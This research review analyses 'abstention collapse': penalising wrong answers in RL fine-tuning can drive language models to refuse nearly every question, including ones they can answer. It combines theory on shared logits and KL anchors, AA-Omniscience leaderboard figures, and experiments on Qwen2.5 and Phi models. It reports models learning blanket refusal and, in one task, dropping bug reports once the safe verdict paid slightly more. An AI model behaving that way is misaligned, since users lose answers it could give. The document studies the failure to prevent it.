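| Undecided on easy questions | 0.02 | 0.50 | −0.008 | +0.045 | +0.037 |

If they had to answer every question, all three models would get 39% right and lose 0.22 points per question on average. But the second and third drift in opposite directions, because the weighted average of q is 0.26 for the second and 0.78 for the third. The first model drifts down, as the blanket-answering condition predicts, but about 45 times more slowly than the second.

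A faster downward push early in training can still lead to a better policy. Suppose only the common component moves. The second model's push is faster at first, but it would reach zero once the model answered about 86% of the easy questions and 6% of the hard ones, which is close to the best policy. The first model's push is slower, but the model has the same logit for both groups, so its weights stay equal, the push stays negative, and its probability of answering keeps falling on both.

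Small differences in p also matter when a model answers nearly every question. A question with p = 0.99 has ten times the weight of one with p = 0.999, although the two would look identical in a modest sample of responses. To predict the early direction of training for such a model, a developer would have to read the model's probability of abstaining directly, because estimating it by counting abstentions would take far too many samples.

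### A base model with a sharp threshold

Some base models may come close to having an answering rule of their own. They answer when q is above some value θ₀ and abstain below it, with a narrow band of indecision in between. Che and colleagues write the starting logit of such a model as

v₀ = k(q − θ₀)

where a large k makes the threshold sharp. With k = 30, the model answers half the time at q = θ₀, 95% of the time when q is 0.1 higher, and 5% of the time when q is 0.1 lower. The weight p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at the threshold to 0.045 at a distance of 0.1 and to 0.0025 at a distance of 0.2. Almost all of the shared push then comes from questions with q close to θ₀, and its direction depends on whether those marginal questions are worth answering:

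- If θ₀ is below t*, marginal answers lose reward and the push is downward.
- If θ₀ is above t*, marginal answers gain reward and the push is upward.

A base model that answers only when it is at least 60% confident would become more willing to answer at λ = 1, where t* is 0.5, and less willing at λ = 3, where t* is 0.75. The average q of the training set no longer affects the direction of this change.

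This needs a strong assumption. The threshold must be sharp enough that the number of questions and the reward from answering them hardly vary across the undecided band. Otherwise, many hard questions just outside the band can outweigh the questions inside it. Che and colleagues call this assumption the least rigorous step in this part of their argument. The model's abstentions must also depend on its chance of being right, which excludes refusals caused by safety rules or formatting habits.

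Under the same assumption, the downward push acts as a correction. Lowering every logit equally raises the model's own threshold, and the push fades as that threshold approaches t*. A model that answers too freely has to move downward to reach the best policy, so an early downward direction, which Che and colleagues call a drift toward collapse, does not by itself show whether the model will collapse or reach that policy.

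### The critical penalty on AA-Omniscience

A public leaderboard gives a rough way to apply this to existing models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions across 42 topics. The prompt told each model to answer only if it was confident and otherwise to abstain. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention or a partly correct answer 0. Only three models scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question.

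With a different penalty, a model's score would be its share of correct answers minus λ times its share of wrong ones. The score reaches zero at

critical penalty = correct answers/wrong answers

Above this penalty, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted is below t*. If the model has a sharp threshold, it attempts only questions with q above θ₀, so its accuracy on them is at least θ₀. θ₀ must then be below t*, which means that training will at first push the model towards abstaining. Che and colleagues use this reasoning to conclude that a penalty of 1 would at first push at least 33 of the more than 36 models they count on the leaderboard towards abstaining.

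Scores have risen a great deal since then. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, so its score implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's shares of correct and wrong answers follow from its score and its hallucination rate of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct.

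| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Critical penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | −6 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | about 0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | +5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 54% | 40% | +13 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | +46 | 3.1 |
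| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | +54 | about 13 |

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places for accuracy on v1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The critical penalty, however, depends on errors as well as accuracy. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but its critical penalty is only about a quarter as high because it makes almost five times as many errors.

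Che and colleagues infer from such differences that no single penalty is safe for training all models. A penalty of 4.5 would leave Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of about +38 and Fable 5.1 with about −31. A lower penalty, such as 0.7, would give every model in the table a positive score, but its threshold would be only 0.41, so it would reward answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. That would defeat the purpose of the penalty for most developers.

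A higher critical penalty also does not mean a model is better. Claude 4.5 Haiku has a lower critical penalty than GPT-5 but scores better at any penalty above about 0.83, because it answers far fewer questions and so loses less as the penalty rises.

These figures are at best a rough guide to what would happen in a training run. The leaderboard tests finished products that have already been through several kinds of training, and Jackson and colleagues selected questions that were difficult for the leading models of 2025. A model's critical penalty is higher on easier questions. A developer would need to measure it on the training questions, with the training prompt.

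### Why a positive score can hide a downward push

A negative score implies a downward push under the sharp-threshold assumption, but a positive score does not imply an upward one. The score counts every answer equally, whereas the push depends mostly on questions the model sometimes answers and sometimes declines. A model can earn most of its points on questions it always answers, which barely affect the update, while losing reward on the ones it sometimes declines.

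Suppose half the questions are easy, with q = 0.9, half are hard, with q = 0.3, and the penalty is 1. Models A and B both answer the easy questions 99% of the time. On the hard questions, model A answers each one with probability 0.5, while model B answers half of them with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.01. On average, both models get 52% of all questions right and 22% wrong, so they have the same score of +30 and the same critical penalty of 2.3. The shared push is −0.046 for model A and +0.002 for model B, but a leaderboard that reports only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions would show the same average results for both.

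Che and colleagues give an example in which the model answers only when its confidence reaches a sharp threshold, θ₀ = 0.30. It is right on 53.2% of the questions it attempts, which is enough for a positive score at λ = 1. But its answers near the threshold are right only about 30% of the time, so training at first pushes it to answer less often.

Gemini 3 Pro may have been a real case of a model that, at λ = 1, would gain reward by answering every question but lose reward by answering the ones it was undecided about. When it appeared in November 2025, it led the leaderboard by a wide margin, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to its accuracy. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives its accuracy as 54% and its hallucination rate as 88%, so it attempted at least 94% of the questions. Answering everything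 would have gained reward at λ = 1, since the model was right on more than half of all questions even if the ones it declined are counted as wrong. But a model that declines so few questions probably has a very low threshold for answering, and the questions on which it wavers between answering and abstaining are probably among those it is least likely to get right. Training at λ = 1 would therefore probably have begun by making it more cautious, but there would have been no overall loss from answering to push it to abstain on everything.

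A model's score can also rise while its threshold for answering falls. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Its hallucination rate also rose by 14 points to 50%, because it answered more often when it was uncertain. Opus 5 may well start penalty training with a stronger downward push despite its higher score.

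The blanket-answering condition is hard to check from a leaderboard for a different reason. It depends on q̄ over all questions, and nobody knows how often a model would have been right on those it declined. q̄ must lie between the share of correct answers and that share plus the share of abstentions. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the range was about 0.36 to 0.69, which includes the threshold of 0.5 at λ = 1. A tester would have to make the model answer every question to find out which side of the threshold q̄ falls on.

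### Changing the questions or the starting model

Developers can change the early direction of training without changing the penalty, most directly by changing the mix of questions. In the example with q = 0.25 and q = 0.95, answering every question breaks even at λ = 1 when hard questions make up 64% of the set. At λ = 4.5, it breaks even when they make up 19%. But removing hard questions takes away the ones from which the model should learn to abstain.

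Retrieval can raise q, because a question that the model could not answer from memory may become easy when the prompt includes documents that contain the answer. In the 80/20 mix, retrieval would have to raise the hard questions from q = 0.25 to 0.39 for blanket answering to break even at λ = 1, and to 0.79 at λ = 4.5. Che and colleagues think it plausible, though they did not test it, that curated or retrieval-supported training data often avoids the condition. They offer this as one reason why some other groups have trained with penalties without runaway abstention.

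The 80/20 example is based on their own training set. They chose 80% of the questions from those the base model got right 15–35% of the time and 20% from those it got right at least 90% of the time, so that answering every question would lose reward. An automatic grader compared the answers with reference answers and marked some correct ones wrong because they used a different name or language. A manual check raised the estimated accuracy on the hard group from 23% to about 30–35% and put the average for the whole set at about 46%. At that average, the break-even penalty is 0.85, far below the 4.5 they used. With a penalty nearer to 1, a grading error of this size could change the predicted direction.

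Earlier training can change both q and the confidence profile. A supervised warm-up that teaches the model to abstain on questions it gets wrong lowers p on hard questions, and therefore their weight, as in the third row of the table of base models. If the warm-up also leaves the model undecided on questions it could answer, the early push may be upward. Models that know little can have a strong habit of abstaining. On the original version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Hard questions would have almost no weight for this model at the start of penalty training.

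General caution helps a base model less than caution on the questions it is likely to get wrong. If a model answers every question half the time, all questions have equal weight in early training, so if answering every question would lose reward on average, training pushes the model to answer less often. This push is about 25 times as strong as for a model that answers every question 99% of the time. One 7-billion-parameter model that Che and colleagues trained started out answering only about half of the questions it could answer, and this did not protect it from being pushed to answer less.

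## Why can a model stop answering questions it can solve?

When answering every question loses reward overall, early updates shared across questions make a model less likely to answer even the easy ones. Two corrections could reverse this, but Che and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of models, both fade as the model stops answering. The first is the reward for good answers, which should teach the model to tell easy questions from hard ones. The second is the KL anchor, which should pull the model back if it strays too far from its base version.

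### Three conditions for collapse

Their model has an internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right. A function turns the signal into a number φ between 0 and 1, and the logit of answering is

v = c₀ + c₄φ

All questions share the offset c₀, and c₄ sets the weight of the signal. Training adjusts c₀, c₄ and two parameters that shape φ. Because φ stays between 0 and 1, the logits of two questions can differ by at most |c₄|. Che and colleagues call this a shared, bounded readout.

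Collapse occurs in this model only if answering every question loses reward, questions share a bounded readout, and abstaining is a discrete action that the model samples during training. The table shows what happens without these conditions in the earlier simulation of easy questions (q = 0.9) and hard ones (q = 0.2) at λ = 4.5. The signal is noisy, so even the best policy answers only 25.9% of the questions. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

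| Change to the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Abstains on everything at time 10,000 |
| Penalty of 1, so that blanket answering gains reward | Reaches the best policy |
| A separate logit for each question | Answers 25.9% |
| An unbounded signal | Escapes by about time 10,000 and reaches the best policy |
| No abstaining in training; the model reports its confidence and the developer applies a threshold afterwards | Answers 24.6% |

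With a bounded readout, a low enough offset makes the logit negative for every question, including those with the strongest signals. If the signal has no upper limit, a few of those questions keep a positive logit however far the offset falls, and the model continues to answer them.

### Why the anchor's pull fades

For the choice between answering and abstaining, the anchor charges β times

KL = p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

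where p₀ is the base model's probability of answering. The derivative of this with respect to p is log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)). Each term is a logit, so the difference is v − v₀. The derivative of p with respect to v is p(1 − p), and multiplying the two gives

change in KL per unit of v = p(1 − p)(v − v₀)

The reward gradient is multiplied by the same factor. Che and colleagues point out that the saturation that slows learning from reward therefore also weakens the term meant to keep a model near its base.

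The next table compares the two forces when every question has the same p. The base model answers 88% of the time (v₀ ≈ 2), β is 0.01, and an answer loses 1.475 points on average, as in the simulation.

| Logit v | Probability of answering | Downward push from reward | Upward pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.0050 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.155 | 0.0042 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0098 | 0.00047 |
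| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000067 | 0.0000054 |

As the model answers less often, the anchor pulls harder until the answer rate falls to about a third, and then its pull weakens. The pull keeps growing relative to the push, from 1.4% of it in the first row to 8% in the last, but the two would balance only at a logit of about −145.

The shared factor matters when hard questions make the model less likely to answer easy ones and only the anchor still counteracts this. A model trained without the anchor (β = 0) would collapse in much the same way, so the anchor does not cause the collapse.

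### What total abstention costs

As p falls to 0, the first term of the divergence approaches 0 and the second approaches log(1/(1 − p₀)). For a base model that answers 88% of the time, this limit is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. The divergence never exceeds this limit as p falls from p₀, however negative the logit becomes.

A developer can therefore compare two scores. The base model pays no anchor charge but loses reward by answering too much. A model that always abstains earns 0 and pays β · log(1/(1 − p₀)). Total abstention has the higher score whenever β is below

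critical β = base model's average loss/log(1/(1 − p₀))

Che and colleagues calculate this for base models that answer at different rates. Their figures imply a fairly mild set of questions, on which a model that always answers loses about 0.28 points per question.

| Base model answers | Anchor cost of total abstention | Critical β |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.139 |
| 88% | 2.1 | 0.116 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 0.089 |
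| 99% | 4.6 | 0.060 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.041 |

A larger loss raises the critical β. In the λ = 4.5 simulation, a base model that answered 88% of each kind of question would lose about 1.3 points per question, and the critical β would be about 0.6.

Developers usually set β much lower. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor results at 0 and 2. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 0.001 for one training run. In that run, the developers also replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. In penalty training, such a replacement would lower v₀ to the value the model had drifted to, and the anchor would then hold the model there.

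Some recent work has no anchor. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) sets β to 0, and so does *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), because the anchor did not improve performance. These coefficients are only roughly comparable with the critical values, since an anchor's strength depends on the scale of the rewards.

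The critical β concerns only two policies, total abstention and the base model. If β is below this value, the anchor does not make total abstention worse than the base model, but training may still end at a different policy. A policy that answers only the easy questions may well score higher than both.

### Why an entropy bonus fails too

An entropy bonus offers limited protection because the derivative of the entropy with respect to v is −v · p(1 − p), which contains the same factor. The bonus acts like an anchor to a base model that answers half the time, and a model that always abstains loses at most log 2 (about 0.69) times the weight of the bonus.

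This is compatible with Mei and colleagues' finding that an entropy bonus speeds up learning, because the model learns faster toward the policy that maximizes reward and entropy combined. For a shared offset, with an average loss of 0.3 points per answer and a bonus weight of 0.01, that policy has a logit of −30 for answering, so the model almost never answers.

More generally, a regularizing term fails in this way if its slope in p grows more slowly than 1/p as p approaches 0. The slopes of the entropy and the usual anchor grow only like log(1/p), so their products with p go to zero. A term such as −log p has a slope of −1/p, so its product with p stays at −1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyzes this type of regularizer, called a log barrier, for policies with a separate logit for each option.

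### Reversing the divergence

The usual anchor, KL(policy ‖ base), averages over responses from the current model. The reversed version, KL(base ‖ policy), averages over responses from the base model, so it keeps charging for answers that the base model would have given and the current one does not. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares its effect to an anchor dataset that makes the model rehearse what it already knew. For the choice between answering and abstaining, its derivative is

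change in reversed KL per unit of v = p − p₀

As p approaches 0, the pull approaches β · p₀ and does not fade. The cost of total abstention is infinite.

If the reversed anchor acted only on the shared offset, the model would still answer rarely. With an average loss of 0.3 points and β = 0.01, the probability of answering would stop falling at about 3%, compared with less than one in a trillion under the usual anchor. At 3%, the model could at least keep learning from its answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning concentrates models on a single problem-solving strategy, proves a bound consistent with the 3% figure. Under the reversed divergence, the total share of all inferior options is at most β times their share in the base model, divided by the smallest gap in reward.

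The code for standard training sometimes computes the gradient of the reversed divergence, although developers don't intend this and Che and colleagues write that standard training does not use that divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a popular way of estimating the anchor, which GRPO uses, produces this gradient for a single choice. Putting the logarithm of the probability ratio into the reward instead gives the usual gradient. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a weak anchor, the two versions gave similar results, probably because the model stayed close to its base. The difference should matter for a collapsing model, because it moves far from its base.

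It isn't clear how much protection GRPO's version would give in practice. The average pull is β · p₀, but nearly all of it comes from the rare responses that contain an answer. At p = 0.001 and p₀ = 0.88, one response in a thousand contains an answer and carries a weight of 880. A small batch would usually contain no such response, and when one did appear, the cap many developers place on update size would remove most of its effect.

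The reversed direction may also lower accuracy. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with both versions at β = 0.05. In relative terms, scores with the usual gradient were on average 6% higher than with GRPO's version on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. A smaller β gave better results for both versions, so developers have a reason to keep their anchors weak.

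### How the reward rises while answers disappear

The course of the collapse follows from a short calculation. Let D be the average loss per answer, and suppose p is already small and the same for all questions. The factor p(1 − p) is then close to p, so the offset falls at a rate of D · p. Since p is close to e^v, it shrinks at a rate of D · p². The solution is

1/p = 1/p_start + D · t

After a while p is about 1/(D · t), and the mean reward, −D · p, is about −1/t. The loss per answer, D, cancels out, so a harsher penalty makes answers become rare sooner but barely changes the reward curve. With D = 1.475, the model answers about one question in 150 at time 100 and one in 1,500 at time 1,000.

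Che and colleagues prove a version of this law for the full readout, in which c₄ and φ also change. Until shortly before the escape, the loss lies between a constant times 1/(t · log² t) and another constant times 1/t. Their simulation with λ = 4.5 and β = 0.001 gave these values:

| Training time | Mean reward | −1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.042 | −0.033 |
| 100 | −0.0071 | −0.010 |
| 300 | −0.0019 | −0.0033 |
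| 1,000 | −0.00051 | −0.0010 |
| 6,000 | −0.000053 | −0.00017 |

The reward curve looks like successful training, as in the earlier ten-question example. It starts at about −1.3, climbs steeply and levels off just below zero. The best possible policy would earn only +0.074, so a model that abstains on every question achieves about 95% of the possible improvement.

Changing the anchor strength from 0.0001 to 0.01 made little difference to this curve. An anchor on the parameters, which penalizes their squared distance from the base values, worked much better because its pull does not contain p(1 − p). With it, the model answered 23.4% of the questions. The model reached almost the best coverage when the signal was clearer, but still abstained on every question when it was weak. Che and colleagues warn that theorists who model the KL anchor as a parameter penalty will underestimate the risk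 of collapse.

### Why escape comes late

A model on this plateau still learns because it occasionally answers. When answers are rare, the shared push is an average of the questions' expected rewards, weighted by e^(c₄φ). As c₄ grows in magnitude, the weight shifts towards easy questions. In the simulation, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. If the signal separated the two groups perfectly, the push would turn upward once the model answered easy questions about 7.6 times as often as hard ones, which corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.

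Reaching even that modest difference takes a long time. Training changes c₄ only when the model answers, and the probability of answering falls roughly as 1/t. The model therefore gives about as many answers between times 1,000 and 10,000 as between 100 and 1,000. The size of c₄ grew with the logarithm of time, and each increase of 1 required about eight times as much total training. The mean reward turned positive at about time 11,460, or slightly earlier, at 8,745, with a stronger anchor (β = 0.01).

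Even then, a user of the model might not see any answers. During training, the model samples whether to answer, so a probability of one in a thousand still produces an occasional answer. Developers often deploy models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely option, so the model answers only if p is above one half. When the mean reward turns positive, the rare answers mostly go to easy questions, but p is still far below one half on all of them. Greedy answers returned only at about time 33,000, when the offset had climbed back.

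The delay depends strongly on the penalty and on the quality of the signal:

| Penalty λ | Weak signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less | 10 or less |
| 4 | over 10 million | 21,000 | 7,400 |
| 4.5 | over 10 million | 33,000 | over 10 million |

Each entry is the time by which greedy decoding was producing answers again. At λ = 3.5, answering every question loses about one point per question, yet no lasting collapse occurs, so the three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Better self-knowledge does not reliably protect a model either. With the strong signal and λ = 4.5, the best policy answers 46.9% of the questions, but the trained model abstained on every question for longer than the medium-signal model did. Che and colleagues checked that this irregularity is real but offer no simple explanation.

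Training can also be slow to move away from a suboptimal dominant option when abstention isn't available. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that softmax policy gradient can take exponentially long in problems with many successive decisions, even with exact gradients and a favorable start. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) attributes the delay to options that are worse than the dominant one. These lower the average reward, so the dominant option scores above average and becomes even more likely. The paper's remedy reduces the influence of rare responses that score below average.

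That remedy would interfere with a penalty for wrong answers. In its extreme form, it ignores every below-average response, so wrong answers would no longer count against answering. At λ = 4.5, a model with a fixed q of 0.6 would then learn to answer every time, although the break-even threshold is 0.82.

### Lost answers also slow the learning of correctness

A model could avoid collapse by becoming accurate enough that answering every question no longer loses reward on average. But an abstention earns 0 whether or not the model knows the answer, so the reward depends on correctness only when the model answers. As the probability of answering, p, falls, updates to the parameters that determine the accuracy of its answers, q, shrink in proportion.

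Che and colleagues simulated this by letting q improve during training, up to a maximum of 0.95. Average correctness had to rise by 0.27 before answering every question was worthwhile. It had risen by only 0.005 by about time 10,000, when the mean reward turned positive. By then, the model had given only as many answers as a model that always answers would give in about 12 units of time. Average correctness passed the threshold at about time 29,000, long after the collapse.

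The anchor has a smaller effect, which slightly favours abstention when training has changed the model's answers a great deal. The divergence over whole responses has three parts: the choice to answer, the wording of answers and the wording of abstentions. The second part penalises the model only when it answers, so the model can avoid that penalty by abstaining. In the simulation, this effect shifted the escape by less than 0.1 units of time.

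### How far the proof reaches

The 1/t law applies to the four-parameter readout, trained with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Parts of the proof also rest on conditions that Che and colleagues checked in their runs but did not derive. One is that the anchor offsets no more than half of the reward's effect on the loss; in the simulation it never offset more than 0.8%. Real training estimates gradients from samples, which makes the plateau noisier. At p = 0.001, more than 99% of groups of eight responses contain no answer.

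They extend the result to models that write whole responses. The shared factor appears in any such model where one logit decides whether to answer and doesn't affect the wording. The decay law also requires the model to use separate parameters for writing answers and writing abstentions. Finally, either the model's correctness must have a ceiling low enough that answering every question keeps losing reward, or the developer must show from the training records that the collapse will finish before correctness improves enough to stop it.

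Ordinary transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not meet these requirements because they use the same parameters to decide whether to answer, to write answers and to write abstentions, with no separate offset for the decision. Once a transformer almost always abstains, the anchor on the wording of its abstentions acts at nearly full strength, and the resulting updates also change the parameters behind its answers. These updates might revive the answers or suppress them further, and the theorem does not determine which. It is also uncertain how well a bounded readout describes a transformer. A network that can make the logits of easy and hard questions differ widely should escape near-constant abstention sooner.

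A model may still show the effect a theorem describes even if the theorem does not cover that model. Mei and Osband give an exact example in which their guarantee fails once different situations share parameters, yet their method still sped up recovery in a neural network that classified handwritten digits. Experiments are needed to determine whether transformers collapse, and Che and colleagues ran some. *KARL* (2026) independently describes an "abstention trap" in language models trained with rewards of +1, 0 and −1.

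## Has this collapse been observed in language models?

This collapse has been observed, but so far only in small models. Che and colleagues produced it in two language models in August 2026, and by November two other groups had reported models that ended up abstaining on nearly everything. In the earlier simulation at λ = 4.5, coverage fell to 0 even where the best policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions, but q was fixed, so the model could not have lost the ability to answer. Training a language model can also damage that ability, so the experiment has to rule this out.

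### Collapse within ten steps

Che and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on short factual questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA. They used the mixture described earlier, with 80% hard questions and 20% easy ones, and a penalty of 4.5, which puts the break-even threshold at 0.818.

The model chose between answering and refusing with its first token, which the training program restricted to two symbols, one for each choice. A refusal ended the response immediately. The probability of answering could therefore be read from the model's output without sampling. The training program computed advantages with the unbiased leave-one-out method to rule out a flaw in the estimator as the cause of a collapse.

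The table follows 500 easy questions that were held out of training, in three runs with different random seeds.

| Run | Median p at start | Median p at step 10 | Median p at step 8,000 | Questions it could still answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.0059 | 0.0000005 | 461 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.0076 | 0.000016 | 433 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.0037 | 0.0000004 | 432 |

A probability that rounds to 1.000 has a logit of at least 7.6, and 0.0076 has a logit of about −4.9, so the median logit fell by more than 12 in ten steps. In the earlier worked example, a model at p = 0.99 needed about 180 updates to fall to 0.5. One update of a real network can move the logit by a unit or more, so saturation evidently gives little protection against collapse.

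To test whether the model could still answer correctly, Che and colleagues fixed the first token to the answer symbol and sampled 256 answers to each question. Average accuracy stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 throughout training. The last column of the table counts the questions that passed a stricter test. At every checkpoint, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the question's accuracy had to be above 0.818, which takes roughly 220 right answers out of 256. At step 10, when the model had already almost stopped answering, between 486 and 498 of the 500 questions passed. The grader almost never marked a wrong answer as right, so these counts are more likely too low than too high.

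### Removing the hard questions' reward

The rewards on the easy questions cannot explain the fall, because answering them earns points on average even at this penalty. To test whether the hard questions caused it, Che and colleagues repeated each run with the same random numbers but set the hard questions' reward advantages to zero. The hard questions stayed in the training batches, and the KL anchor still acted on them.

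In all three repeats, the median probability of answering the easy questions was 1.000 at every measurement. The two versions differed only in the reward from hard questions, so that reward must have caused the collapse. It could affect the model's behavior on the held-out easy questions only through the parameters that all questions share.

The control does not rule out the possibility that the model could not tell easy questions from hard ones when it chose its first token. In that case, abstaining on all of them would be the best policy available to it. But there is some evidence that the model could partly tell them apart. A simple confidence readout, fitted to the 1.5B model's internal state, initially put 47% of the easy questions above the threshold, so the model probably had at least part of the information it needed.

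Che and colleagues also measured how strongly training was still changing the model at the end. On a fixed batch of questions, the norm (overall size) of the reward gradient was 0 in all three collapsed runs, and the anchor's gradient on the choice to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control at the same step, the norm of the reward gradient was 108. This agrees with the theory that both gradients shrink together. However, the exact zero comes from sampling, because if every sampled response is a refusal, all rewards are equal and all advantages are zero. The expected gradient is tiny but not zero, so a very rare answer could still restart learning.

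### A larger model that recovered

That may have happened in a run with Qwen2.5-7B. When offered the option to abstain, the model answered 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% without the option. Its median probability of answering the easy questions started at about 0.56, collapsed by step 10, and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. In the control, the median rose to 0.93 by step 10 and then to 1.000.

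Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the penalized model began answering again. At the end, its median was 1.0 but its mean was 0.65, so it still abstained on roughly a third of the easy questions. The reward gradient had returned, with a norm of 131. Che and colleagues report that the recovery favored questions where there was most to gain from answering, which suggests that the model could distinguish between questions and had abstained for thousands of steps on some that were worth answering.

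The late escape fits the theory, but the evidence is a single run. It also doesn't show that developers can just wait, because a developer who stopped training after a few hundred or even 5,000 steps would have had a model that answered almost nothing.

### Limits of these experiments

Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and Che and colleagues built the question mixture so that answering everything would lose reward, a great deal of it when the penalty was 4.5. The runs therefore show that collapse can happen under these conditions, but they are weak evidence of how often developers would meet it with their own data and penalties.

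The forced first token makes the setting more artificial, because the model had to decide whether to abstain before writing any reasoning. A model solving a mathematics problem can try it first and abstain if the attempt fails. A one-token refusal also has no wording for the anchor to act on, so these runs cannot show how the anchor's pull on written abstentions would affect a collapse, which the theory also leaves open. Che and colleagues list free-form refusals as untested.

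### Mathematics problems and written refusals

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used a setup closer to ordinary training. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, without selecting problems to make answering score worse than abstaining. The prompt asked for a final line with either a number or "I don't know", so the model could work on the problem before deciding. Before training, it abstained on 2% of problems and was right on 70.1% of those it answered. Answering everything would therefore break even with abstaining at a penalty of about 2.3.

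| Penalty λ | Break-even threshold | Runs | Abstentions after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 2 | 99% or more |

At the highest penalty, both models abstained on every problem that the base model had solved in all eight of its attempts. Eight correct attempts are weaker evidence of ability than 256 forced answers. A model with q = 0.85 on a problem, which is below the threshold of 0.90, would still answer it correctly eight times in a row about 27% of the time. But it is hard to believe that nearly all of these problems were below the threshold.

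In the run at λ = 2.9, answering everything lost reward at the start, but the model kept answering. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 0.75, which was high enough for answering to gain reward on average. This rise probably didn't come mainly from choosing easier problems, since accuracy rose by a similar amount in the runs at λ = 0.59, where the model hardly abstained. At λ = 2.9, average correctness had to rise by only about 0.05, compared with 0.27 in the simulation by Che and colleagues, where improvement came far too late to help. At λ = 9.4, it had to rise by 0.20, and the two models reached accuracies of only 0.80 and 0.77 before they stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

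Bottman and Oblomkov also measured how far questions share an update in a separate task, where models judged whether computer programs were correct. Models received a fixed reward for calling any program correct, whether or not it was, and could receive a different reward for giving an input that exposed a bug. Calling a program correct was therefore a safe option, much like abstaining. For two models, an update on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy ones 0.89 and 0.99 times as far as an update on other buggy programs did. A ratio of 1 would mean that the update moves the verdict on both kinds of program equally, as a component common to every logit would. When the safe verdict had a slightly higher average reward, both models almost stopped reporting bugs. One of them was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, so this kind of collapse is not confined to Qwen models.

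### Other collapses, and runs without one

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for success, a smaller reward c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, so the break-even threshold was c. When they trained a language model on mathematics problems with leave-one-out advantages, it could end up always abstaining.

They examined the effect more closely with a small neural network that moved through mazes and could retreat to a safe square. At c = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value of 0.3 or more, it quickly learned to only retreat. An entropy bonus did not help, as the theory predicts. Useful training was possible when c stayed below the network's current success rate, which matches the condition on blanket answering.

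A different training objective gave much better results, so an inability to recognize hard problems does not fully explain the collapse. Arora and colleagues replaced the expected reward with a weighted sum of the log probability of success and the log probability of avoiding an error. The gradient of this sum does not vanish when the model almost always falls back. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate was 3.1 points lower than after training with a plain 1/0 reward.

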